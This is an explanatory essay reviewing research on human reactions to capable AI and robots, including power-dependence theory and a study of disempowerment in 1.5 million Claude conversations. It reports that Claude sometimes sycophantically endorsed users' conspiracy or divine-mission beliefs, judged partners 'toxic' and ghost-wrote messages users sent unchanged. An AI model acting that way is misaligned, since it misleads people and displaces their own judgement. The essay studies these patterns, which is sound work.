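People can feel outdone as members of a group as well as individually. A football supporter feels beaten when her team loses, although she didn't play. If people think of humanity as their team, a machine's success could trouble them even when it has nothing to do with their own work or talents.

In experiments in the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided strangers into groups by a coin toss or something equally trivial, and people still gave more money to members of their own group. The difference between humans and machines is far more obvious, so psychologists have asked whether people react to capable machines as they might to a rival group of humans.

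### Jobs and identity

Intergroup threat theory, which grew out of work by Walter and Cookie Stephan in the 1980s, explains hostility between groups by what people think they stand to lose. It distinguishes realistic threats, which endanger people's jobs, safety or resources, from symbolic threats, which endanger their values and identity. Researchers who study machines usually call the second kind identity threats, meaning threats to people's sense of what makes humans distinct. A robot that takes over the packing in a warehouse is a realistic threat to the people who did that work. A program that writes a moving poem can make people wonder what is special about being human, even if it takes nobody's job.

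Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, describe another reason people might be wary of AI. When a group seems competent but its intentions are unclear, people tend to admire its abilities and worry about what it might do. People usually rate AI as highly competent, but their ratings of its warmth vary.

### Robots that look human and outperform people

For *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 Americans a four-minute film about robotics. It included an interview with either an android that closely resembled its engineer or a small humanoid robot that was clearly a machine. About half of the participants were told that the new robots could beat people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the rest were told only that the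 robots could do these things.

When the film said that robots outperformed people, participants who saw the android found robots more threatening and were less willing to support robotics research than those who saw the humanoid. When the film made no comparison with people, the two robots seemed about equally threatening. The researchers suggest that a superior machine is easier to accept if it looks different enough from people that it doesn't seem like competition.

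A robot's looks alone can also cause some worry. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, showed each of 182 people pictures of one robot and asked how far they agreed that it could do harm, for example by lessening the value of human existence or damaging relations between people. On a seven-point scale, androids averaged 3.2, humanoids 2.6 and robots with no human features 2.2. The difference was explained by how human the robot looked, not by how much of a mind people thought it had. But all three averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole disagreed that the robots could do harm, even the androids.

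In a second study, 51 psychology students thought that androids did the most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, which explained why they expected more harm from androids. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors. Groups often react harshly to outsiders who pose as members, because this makes membership mean less.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI system with autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself), sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy did more than sentience to make AI seem threatening, while sentience did more to make people think that AI deserved moral consideration.

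People worried more about autonomous machines than about sentient ones, even though those who read about a sentient system tended to assume that it was autonomous too. If they mainly feared losing their special place, a machine with feelings should have worried them most, because feeling is what people most often think machines lack. They may be more concerned about what a machine could do on its own initiative than about how closely it resembles them.

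### Changing the definition of human

People who think machines have become too similar to them can restore the difference by changing their idea of what makes someone human. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* describes three experiments with 920 Chinese participants, which distinguished agency (such as planning, thinking and communicating) from experience (such as feelings and desires).

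In the first experiment, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little agency, and a third group read nothing. Participants then rated whether planning, communication and similar abilities were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). Ratings averaged 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones, and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

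In the second experiment, reading about capable robots again led people to rate agency as less essential to humans, but it didn't change how essential they thought experience was. It also made them feel more strongly that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7). In the third, people who read that robots' behaviour showed agency like a human's rated agency as less essential to humans than people who read that it didn't.

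This resembles Tesser's model, in which people who are surpassed at something may come to care less about it. But participants used the rating scale to compare humans with robots. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT communicates well may decide that communication is essential to a chatbot, and give a lower rating without changing her view of people. Ratings of humans alone would avoid this problem.

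Earlier experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, published in 2023 as *The AI Effect*, had a different result. People who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities as more essential to being human, but didn't change their ratings of abilities that machines share. In both cases, people gave relatively more weight to qualities machines seemed to lack. If they keep doing this as AI improves, they will have fewer qualities to choose from, and a machine that convincingly appeared to have feelings would leave very few.

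### Do robots unite people or divide them?

A common rival can bring together people who would otherwise be in conflict. People of different religions, for example, all need to eat and sleep, while robots don't. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) ran six studies with 3,312 participants to test whether thinking about robots makes such similarities more noticeable.

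In one experiment, 323 people read a news article saying either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that automation was largely a myth. They then said which of four kinds of people, such as immigrants or people of a different religion, they would refuse to live near. Those who read about robots taking jobs named 0.38 kinds on average, compared with 0.59 for the others. The differences in this experiment were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. In later experiments, reminders of robots made people more willing to accept outsiders as leaders and family members, and more even-handed when dividing wages. Jackson and colleagues attribute these effects to people identifying more with humanity as a whole.

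Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), psychologists at Wuhan University, asked 400 people to name someone from a group they belonged to or someone from a group they didn't, in *感知机器人威胁降低亲社会倾向* ("Perceived robot threat makes people less helpful"). People who had read that robots would take human jobs were less willing to help the outsider than people who had read that robots were a fad (3.76 against 4.26 out of 7), but they were just as willing to help the insider.

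In another experiment, 161 students wrote letters of encouragement to children in poor areas. Students who had first written about the dangers of robots wrote letters averaging 72 characters, compared with 121 for students who had first written about helpful robots, although lengths varied greatly within each group. Xu and colleagues suggest that robots make people anxious about humanity's future, and that this anxiety leads them to help outsiders less.

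Seeing or reading about capable robots can also make people want clearer social hierarchies. Dolan (2026), in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, reports three experiments by an overlapping research group, with 1,128 Chinese participants in total. People who had read about robots replacing workers felt less in control of their lives, and those who felt less in control more strongly preferred clear hierarchies. In another experiment, reading about robots replacing workers did not strengthen this preference among people who then wrote about a time they had been in control. A video of skilful robots strengthened the preference among people who read that society was disorderly, but not among those who read that it had good laws for dealing with AI.

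Machines that seem friendly may do harm in a different way, by making people see other humans as less human. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes five experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill. In one, 651 people read about a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, a program that made medical diagnoses, or a simple tool for analysing surveys. Only the therapy program had this effect. In another experiment, people who had read about an emotionally skilled customer-service assistant were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff.

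Kim and McGill argue that people put emotionally skilled machines and humans into more similar categories, which makes machines seem more human but also makes humans seem more like machines. When the researchers described a dancing robot as having superhuman powers such as X-ray vision, viewers saw people as more human instead.

### Why the results disagree

Xu and colleagues suggest that Jackson and colleagues made people think about robots without making them feel threatened. This could explain the results of an experiment in which a questionnaire merely reminded people of robots. It is a weaker explanation for the experiment with news articles, because the articles also said that robots were taking people's jobs. Xu and colleagues adapted the same articles and added that robots were a real threat to humanity, so both sets of articles described a threat, but theirs described a greater one.

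Culture can't easily explain the whole difference either. Xu and colleagues also analysed a 2012 survey of 26,751 people in 27 European countries, and found that those who saw robots as more of a threat were less supportive of humanitarian aid. The correlation was weak (−0.15), and a generally pessimistic person might both fear robots and doubt that aid works, but the result points in the same direction as the Chinese experiments. The 2020 paper found that robots reduce prejudice, but according to Xu and colleagues, its data from 37 countries include a rise in prejudice in those that automated fastest. Culture may matter more for the wish for hierarchy. Feng Yu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that Chinese people are relatively accepting of unequal ranks and that the effect might differ in the West.

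Another possible explanation is the design of the machines. Kim and McGill's results suggest that people feel closer to one another when a machine is plainly unlike them, but see one another as less human when it resembles them emotionally. The robots that take jobs in factories and supermarkets are plainly unlike people, so they could have the unifying effect that Jackson and colleagues found. But in one of the Chinese experiments, a video of robots carrying boxes and opening doors made people slightly less helpful, even though those tasks suggest little emotional skill.

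The researchers also measured different things. Someone might become less prejudiced against immigrants in general but also less willing to help a particular person outside their own circle. Chance may also have contributed, because several important results on both sides only just reached statistical significance. Neither experiment with news articles included a neutral article, so reading that robots were a fad may have changed people's attitudes as much as reading that robots were taking over. The degree of threat is a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but to test it, researchers would need to give people in several countries the same articles and measure both prejudice and helpfulness.

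### How people treat machines they deal with

If people saw machines as a rival group, we would expect them to treat machines worse than they treat other people. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared how people responded to a human and to an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, robot or virtual character, that performed equally well. They combined 468 results from 146 of the studies, and some of their findings appear below. The numbers are differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means that responses to the agent were lower than responses to the human.

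| Response | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity and other helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral concern, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
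| Sharing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Own performance at the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

The difference in generosity means that a person dealing with a human would be more generous than another person dealing with an agent about 68% of the time. This need not reflect hostility. Some of the studies used games about sharing money, which a machine has no use for. People might also feel less guilty about harming an agent because they doubt that it can suffer.

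The low competence ratings are harder to justify, since the agents performed as well as the humans. Appearance may partly explain them. People rated agents 0.61 standard deviations less competent than human partners when the two looked different, but when they looked alike, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

On average, people were about as willing to take risks on artificial agents, confide in them and work with them as they were with humans. They would be unlikely to treat a feared rival this way. In competitive or adversarial encounters, they were more satisfied with an artificial opponent than with a human one, by about half a standard deviation. This fits evidence that people find it less hurtful to lose their job to a robot than to another person. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value agents as highly as humans for practical purposes, but not for their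 own sake.

### Does friendly contact help?

Friendly contact between human groups usually reduces prejudice. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. Contact reduces prejudice partly by making people less anxious about dealing with the other group.

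Anxiety also seems to matter in people's dealings with AI. Gabbiadini and colleagues showed 138 people a short video, described as made by either AI or a human. People felt worse about the video if they thought AI had made it, whether or not it contained errors. Those who felt worse were more anxious about dealing with AI, and the more anxious people were less interested in using it. Neither realistic nor identity threat reliably explained the lack of interest. Because the researchers measured feelings, anxiety and interest at the same time, they can't show that one led to the next.

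In an experiment in Turkey, 52 students and a humanoid robot called Doğa took turns asking and answering personal questions. A hidden researcher operated the robot, which gave prepared answers. Afterwards, the students had warmer attitudes towards social robots than 51 students who had never met it. A second experiment, with 148 people from the wider community, also included a group who only sat in the same room as the robot. People who talked with it trusted robots more, and those with more trust tended to have more sympathy for robots and warmer attitudes towards them. People with more sympathy for robots also seemed to have warmer attitudes towards some disadvantaged human groups. Kim and McGill's results would instead suggest that a machine with apparent feelings makes people care less about one another.

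These experiments show that a friendly conversation with a robot can improve attitudes in the short term, but not that it makes people less worried about their jobs. Gordon Allport, who proposed the contact theory in 1954, also thought that contact worked best between groups of equal status. Doğa hadn't outperformed anyone, so the experiments can't show how people would feel about a friendly machine that was clearly better than them. In American surveys, AI use has risen but the public hasn't grown fonder of it, which suggests that everyday contact may not be enough to improve attitudes.

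### Imagined robots

In most of the experiments on threat, participants only read about machines or watched films of them, which is a serious weakness. Some of the machines didn't exist in the form described. Yogeeswaran and colleagues' participants, for example, heard a robot talk about its ability at tennis. People can agree that such a robot is threatening without feeling much threat. They may also guess what the researchers expect, such as when they read that robots are taking people's jobs and are then asked whether robots threaten employment.

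Zhou and colleagues found that when people imagined dealing with an agent, they rated it 0.71 standard deviations worse than a human on qualities such as empathy and rapport, but there was no significant difference when they dealt with one in real time. The imagined and real encounters also differed in other ways, including the qualities that researchers asked about, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people would respond to a real machine as they do to a description.

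People can still feel threatened by capable machines when they actually interact with them. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke describes an experiment in which 104 people interacted with a robot, and a replication in which 589 people interacted online with a simulated AI system. People felt that their status was under threat when the machine was better than humans at tasks relevant to their work. But contrary to Grundke's expectation, those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with it. They may have realised that a machine capable enough to threaten their status would also be useful.

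Imagined machines can still affect politics, because people vote on technologies they have never used. Workplaces provide more realistic evidence of effects on daily life. Xu and colleagues cite research in which the spread of robots at work made employees feel less secure in their jobs, and those who felt less secure were more burnt out and ruder to their colleagues. These employees had real jobs to lose, so their rudeness may have come from job insecurity rather than from seeing robots as a rival group.

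## How do people behave under a power they cannot match?

An employee who resents her firm's robots may still have to work beside them, because she needs the job. Sociologists and psychologists have long studied how people behave towards employers, governments and partners they can't do without. Most of this research concerns power between people, and researchers have only begun to test whether its predictions hold when a machine has the power.

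### Power and dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that nobody simply has power. A person or group has power over someone in particular, and it equals the other's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends on A more the more B wants something A can provide, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the trouble of switching. Emerson measures A's power by how much resistance A could overcome. A can therefore have power over B without using it, which is close to what philosophers mean by domination. Nobody can observe that power until A demands that B do something B would rather not do.

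Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with. They need each other equally, so they take turns. Then one of them makes friends with a third child who has just moved in. Now that he has a choice of playmates, he gradually starts to get his way with his first friend, even if neither of them understands why.

Suppose a freelance designer uses one AI system to write to clients, price jobs and keep her accounts. If the system stopped working, her business might stop for weeks. If the company that runs it has ten million customers who all pay the same, losing her would cost it a ten-millionth of its revenue. The company may treat her well, but it has far more power over her than she has over it.

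### Restoring the balance

According to Emerson, an unequal relationship can become more balanced in only four ways: the weaker side wants less from the other, the weaker side gains alternatives, the stronger side wants more from the other, or the stronger side loses alternatives.

The designer can withdraw by caring less about what the system provides. She might take on fewer clients and write her own letters. This reduces the company's power over her, but it also lowers her income.

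She can also look for alternatives, such as another AI system, a human accountant or her own skills, but they protect her only if she could actually switch to them. A rival system would have to learn about her clients, and her own skills may have faded while she wasn't using them. Two products built on the same model could also fail together.

It is harder for the designer to make the company need her more. Emerson observes that groups keep their most valued members by giving them status, which is easy to grant and which many people value highly. But a chatbot has no obvious need for the designer's praise, and the company has little use for it either. A large hospital would have more to offer, because the company might want to advertise that the hospital uses its product.

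Finally, she can join with other customers, so that the company has to deal with all of them at once. Emerson's example is the labour movement. Users of AI have occasionally done something similar. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. But the users had no lasting organisation or contract, and the company removed the model again in February 2026.

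People can also ease the strain of dependence while remaining just as dependent. Emerson describes an unpopular young woman with strict morals who badly wants to date, and a man who occasionally takes her out while seeing others. When he makes sexual advances, she can lose interest in dating, which ends his power over her, or she can change her moral views so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this change of values "cost reduction". It spares her one painful conflict, but he can still make new demands. Similarly, the designer might object when her AI system starts using her clients' details for advertising, then decide that privacy was never very important. She would feel better, but the company would have as much power over her as before.

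### The system or the company?

In Emerson's theory, power belongs to whoever can grant or withhold what someone else wants. With present chatbots, that is mostly the company, which sets the price, writes the hidden instructions and decides whether the service continues. The designer needs the AI system as a tenant needs a boiler, but the company, like a landlord, controls access to it.

Who holds power is less clear when a system makes decisions that nobody reviews. If a firm's software rejects a job applicant and no one at the firm can say why, the applicant's chances depend on how the software works. The firm could still switch it off, but that may be difficult if it has dismissed the recruiters who used to do the work. Emerson notes that someone can dominate one party while being subservient to another, and here the firm has power over applicants but depends on the software's supplier.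 The system would hold power in the full sense only if it could pursue aims of its own that its makers could not or would not correct.

### Approving of what one depends on

Research on system justification, the tendency to see the arrangements one lives under as fair, suggests that people often give less scrutiny to those they depend on most. According to *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, people are motivated to defend existing institutions, often without realising it. PsyPost's *Why do people defend unjust, inept, and corrupt systems?* summarises a review by the psychologists Aaron Kay and Justin Friesen, who list four conditions that encourage this: a threat to the system, dependence on it, difficulty in leaving it and little personal control. Kay distinguishes system justification from resignation, because people come to believe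 that things are as they should be.

In *The Legitimation of Inequality*, Van der Toorn describes five studies she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. In three of them, covering education, politics and the law, people who depended more on an authority trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it. Dependence may have led people to approve of the authority, or they may have let themselves depend on authorities they already approved of. The other two studies avoided this problem by experimentally making some participants more dependent on an authority than others. The more dependent participants saw the authority as more legitimate and went along with more of its additional requests. They also judged their results to be more favourable, although both groups had received the same results.

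Later work by van der Toorn and others found a similar pattern among American employees. Those who depended more on their pay saw their supervisors as more legitimate. But in a survey experiment in five European countries, 2,677 people read about a government distributing aid after a flood, and those who depended more on the aid thought the government less legitimate. People viewed the government more favorably when it followed fair procedures and when the aid benefited them.

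### Not wanting to know

People who depend on an authority may also avoid finding out how well it is doing. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Shepherd and Kay propose that people who don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government to handle it, so they trust the government more and then avoid information that might weaken that trust.

In their last study, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complicated account of the economy during the downturn after the 2008 financial crisis. The table gives average answers. Participants could tick up to 18 things they might do to get through the recession, such as growing food. They rated dependence and trust on nine-point scales, and their wish to avoid economic news on a seven-point scale.

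| Measure | Simple account | Complicated account |
|---|---|---|
| Things they could do to help themselves | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Feeling that people depend on the government | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trust in the government to manage the economy | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Wish to avoid hearing about the economy | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Another study, of 197 Americans, suggests that avoidance protects people's faith in the government. Among participants hit hardest by the recession, those who had read a complicated account were less interested in articles with gloomy or vague titles than those who had read a simple one, but no less interested in articles with cheerful titles.

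The experiments changed how complicated an issue seemed, not how much people depended on anyone, so the claim that dependence causes trust rests on a correlation between the two. Many of the results barely reached statistical significance, and two of the five studies had fewer than 50 participants. A study of 46 people split into two groups would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation less than 40% of the time, so a series of positive results from studies this small is weaker evidence than it seems.

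If the sequence applies to AI, people should trust AI companies more as the systems become harder to understand. The American surveys show little sign of this. Chatbot use has grown, but most adults have little or no confidence in the companies behind the chatbots. However, most of those adults could stop using a chatbot tomorrow, and the theory would predict more approval among people who can't.

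### Compensatory control

Shepherd and Kay also draw on compensatory control theory, which Kay and several colleagues set out in 2008. It holds that people find it frightening to think that events are random. When they feel less in control of their own lives, they compensate by believing more strongly that something else, such as God or the government, is in control. A powerful AI system might fill the same role. The theory would explain why Chinese participants who read about robots replacing workers felt less in control and preferred clearer hierarchies.

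The theory has done poorly in the most careful replications. In *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs* (2018), Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated one of the original experiments with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants who recalled an event they hadn't controlled believed no more strongly in a controlling God than those who recalled one they had controlled. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more strongly in such a God, but this was not true of the Dutch participants. In the same year, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder failed to confirm a related claim, that people who feel out of control see more patterns in random images.

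These failures are a good reason not to assume that people who feel helpless will put their faith in AI. A lasting loss of control could still have an effect, because spending a few minutes remembering an event is a weak substitute for losing a job or being unable to appeal against a decision.

### Being heard

How an authority treats people can matter as much to them as what it decides. Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, including whether it listens, applies the same rules to everyone and treats people with respect. People accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. In *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler used two experiments and a survey to test whether this also applies to a distant institution, the US Congress. The studies separated people's views of how Congress made laws from their agreement with its decisions.

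In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards found it fairer than those who never spoke did.

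A chatbot can listen to everyone for as long as they like, at almost no cost. That could make many decisions fairer if what people say affects the outcome. But the 1990 result suggests that an employer or welfare office could also make people feel better about a bad decision by having a polite chatbot listen to their objections and then ignore them.

Whether people think a machine's decision is fair depends partly on what is being decided. In an experiment in Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), people thought algorithms about as fair as human managers at assigning work and scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. In a field experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues (2022), workers in an Alibaba warehouse thought it fairer when an algorithm assigned their tasks than when a person did, and they worked faster under the algorithm. Perhaps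 they expected a human supervisor to have favourites.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human one. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. People's doubts about the AI judge had more to do with its accuracy and thoroughness than with its ability to understand a litigant's point of view, so they may come to accept AI judges as they become more convinced that the judges are competent. However, the participants were judging imaginary cases and had no freedom or money of their own at stake.

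### Taking orders from a machine

Obedience differs from taking advice because someone who gives an order expects others to follow it even if they disagree. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* explains that people obey an authority they accept as legitimate even when it can't see them, but resist when it goes beyond its proper role. Emerson's example is a university dean, who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time but not polish the dean's car.

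People seem less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott found this in four experiments with 1,701 people in total, described in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2023). Participants saw the AI supervisor as having less of a mind, which partly explained the difference. People might therefore be more likely to obey an AI system that seemed to have more of a mind.

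Robots have also had trouble getting people to do dull work. In an experiment that Derek Cormier and colleagues published in 2013, a small humanoid robot or a human experimenter told people to keep renaming computer files by hand and urged them on when they tried to stop. Of those with the robot, 46% carried on to the end, against 86% of those with the human, and many people who worked for the robot argued with it first. The experiment had just 27 participants.

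A Polish experiment, *Obedience to Robot* (2023), had a different result. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński based it on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which most people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. A robot gave the orders to some participants and a professor to others. About 90% of each group pressed every button they were asked to press. The groups were small, but there was no sign that people found the robot easier to refuse.

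Participants in the Polish experiment and the people who followed a robot through smoke may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. An AI supervisor would likewise act on an employer's authority. It could also watch everyone all the time, so workers' obedience would depend less on whether they thought it legitimate. A worker who expects to lose her shifts if she ignores the software may follow an instruction she thinks is wrong, and no laboratory can ethically make participants that dependent.

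### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Chatbots rarely give orders, but people can ask to be told what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which gave them access to records that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also helping to judge its own product.

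Situational disempowerment means being moved towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not one's own, or acts that go against one's values. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Deferring to the chatbot or losing a skill is disempowering in this sense only if it has one of these effects.

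One AI model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment potential. It also rated them for authority projection, in which the user treats the chatbot as an authority whose judgement is superior to their own. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the model looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
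|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgements not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for acts against one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In the worst cases involving beliefs, Claude told users that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. Usually the users had supplied the theory and Claude sycophantically agreed. In cases involving values, it called a partner "toxic" or told someone to leave. In cases involving actions, it wrote messages to lovers and relatives that users appeared to send word for word.

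People asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, usually without Claude pushing them to, and they seldom objected to its answers. Most users who projected authority onto Claude treated it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Conversations with authority projection were also more likely to show disempowerment potential.

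The figures for authority projection are less reliable than the others. Severe cases were, oddly, more common than moderate ones. Some conversations were role play, and the model also flagged some in which the user made Claude call them "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

### Potential and harm

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next. For example, a woman who asks Claude to write a message ending her engagement might regret it for years, or might have found the words for what she wanted to say. The researchers compare Claude to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but whether any harm follows depends on how well the doctor serves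 the patient's interests.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realized, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in about one conversation in 5,600, and signs of false beliefs in about one in 2,100. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice have little reason to come back and say so.

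They could also be lower. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, an online summary of the research, commented that the rating model's mistakes might outnumber the real severe cases. The model rated 0.076% of conversations severe for false beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of its severe cases would be mistakes. The researchers compared its ratings with people's, and over 95% were within one level. But this check would count a moderate case that the model rated severe as a success, so it is weak evidence about the severe rate.

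The rates also don't show how many people are affected, because conversations with severe potential for false beliefs are almost certainly not spread evenly among users. If they were, someone who has 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one. But a small number of people in crisis may account for most of them, in which case those people face a great deal of risk and the typical user faces little.

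### A rising trend and higher ratings

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025. People began talking to Claude about personal matters more often, but the share also rose within those subjects. The researchers can't say why. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. As Claude improved, people may also have sent fewer ratings about simple mistakes, which would make other problems look more common.

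Following the same people over time avoids some of these difficulties. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. They distinguished between asking a chatbot for a verdict ("Am I being unreasonable?") and asking for help in reaching one ("How might other people see this?"). Among personal questions, the odds of asking for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict half the time would do so about 58% of the time a year later.

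Requests for verdicts did not grow significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked less often for help with personal writing. The researchers had also chosen people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters. But their result makes it less likely that the trend in Claude's ratings came only from a change in who submitted ratings.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. But ratings were below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a chatbot on such ratings could therefore encourage disempowering answers, just as it can encourage flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic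 used to score answers during training and found that it didn't encourage disempowering answers much, but didn't reliably discourage them either.

### Do findings about human authorities apply to machines?

Emerson's theory should apply to AI systems with little change, because it requires only that one party controls something another wants. The designer is equally dependent whether a person or a machine writes her letters. But the theory is partly a matter of definition, so it shows where power lies better than it predicts what people will do about it.

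Findings that depend on how people feel about an authority are less certain to apply to AI. One explanation for why procedural justice matters is that people take respectful treatment by a judge or a manager as a sign that their community values them. They may not take a machine's politeness that way, though the experiment with AI judges suggests that a hearing still helps. People also obey human superiors partly to avoid embarrassment or an argument, which matter less with a machine.

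People seem to treat AI as a different kind of authority. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were facing with a partner labelled as either an AI system or another participant. The partner was always an AI system. People asked for a verdict in 20% of their messages to the partner labelled AI and 11% of those to the partner labelled human. The partner labelled human had different instructions and wrote differently, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits the other evidence that people resist orders from AI more than opinions they have asked it for.

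System justification is the hardest to judge because the conditions for it are mostly missing. A chatbot user can usually switch to a competitor or stop. Someone whose employer, bank and welfare office all use the same AI system can't, and researchers have barely studied people in that position. They could compare workers who can ask for a human decision with similar workers who can't, and test whether the second group rates the same system as fairer.

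### Contentment as evidence

People who depend on powerful AI systems may say they are content because the systems treat them well, or because they have lowered their expectations, changed their values or avoided bad news. Researchers can't tell which from a satisfaction survey.

People's contentment is weaker evidence that an arrangement is good if many of them would also be content under a bad one. Suppose an arrangement seems equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of people would be content under a good one but only 20% under a bad one. If a person chosen at random is content, the chance that the arrangement is good rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. But if people adapt so well that 60% would be content even under a bad arrangement, the chance rises only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

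Most patients who are happy to depend on a good surgeon have judged sensibly, so contentment is not in itself a sign of oppression. It is better evidence that a system serves people well when they know how they have been using it and could easily stop. Cheng and colleagues gave 52 participants a report on their own messages. Before reading it, only 12 had correctly named the role they most often gave the chatbot. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. The satisfaction of those 25 is stronger evidence than a thumbs up from someone who hasn't yet acted on the chatbot's advice.

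## Is it acceptable to depend on a powerful machine that treats people well?

Suppose an AI system runs a country's hospitals, power grid and courts better than people ever did. It treats everyone kindly, and people who know exactly how it works are happy with it. Some philosophers would still object, drawing on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the US Republican Party. Its best-known living defender is Philip Pettit.

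### The republican objection

For republicans, a free person has no master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces this idea to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree however much leeway the owner allowed. On his account, someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone who can interfere more or less at will dominates that choice. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes.

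Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent machine. In outline, the argument is:

1. People are free only if nobody could interfere at will in their important choices.
2. A vastly more capable AI system could interfere at will in those choices.
3. Therefore, people living under such a system would be unfree, even if it never interfered.

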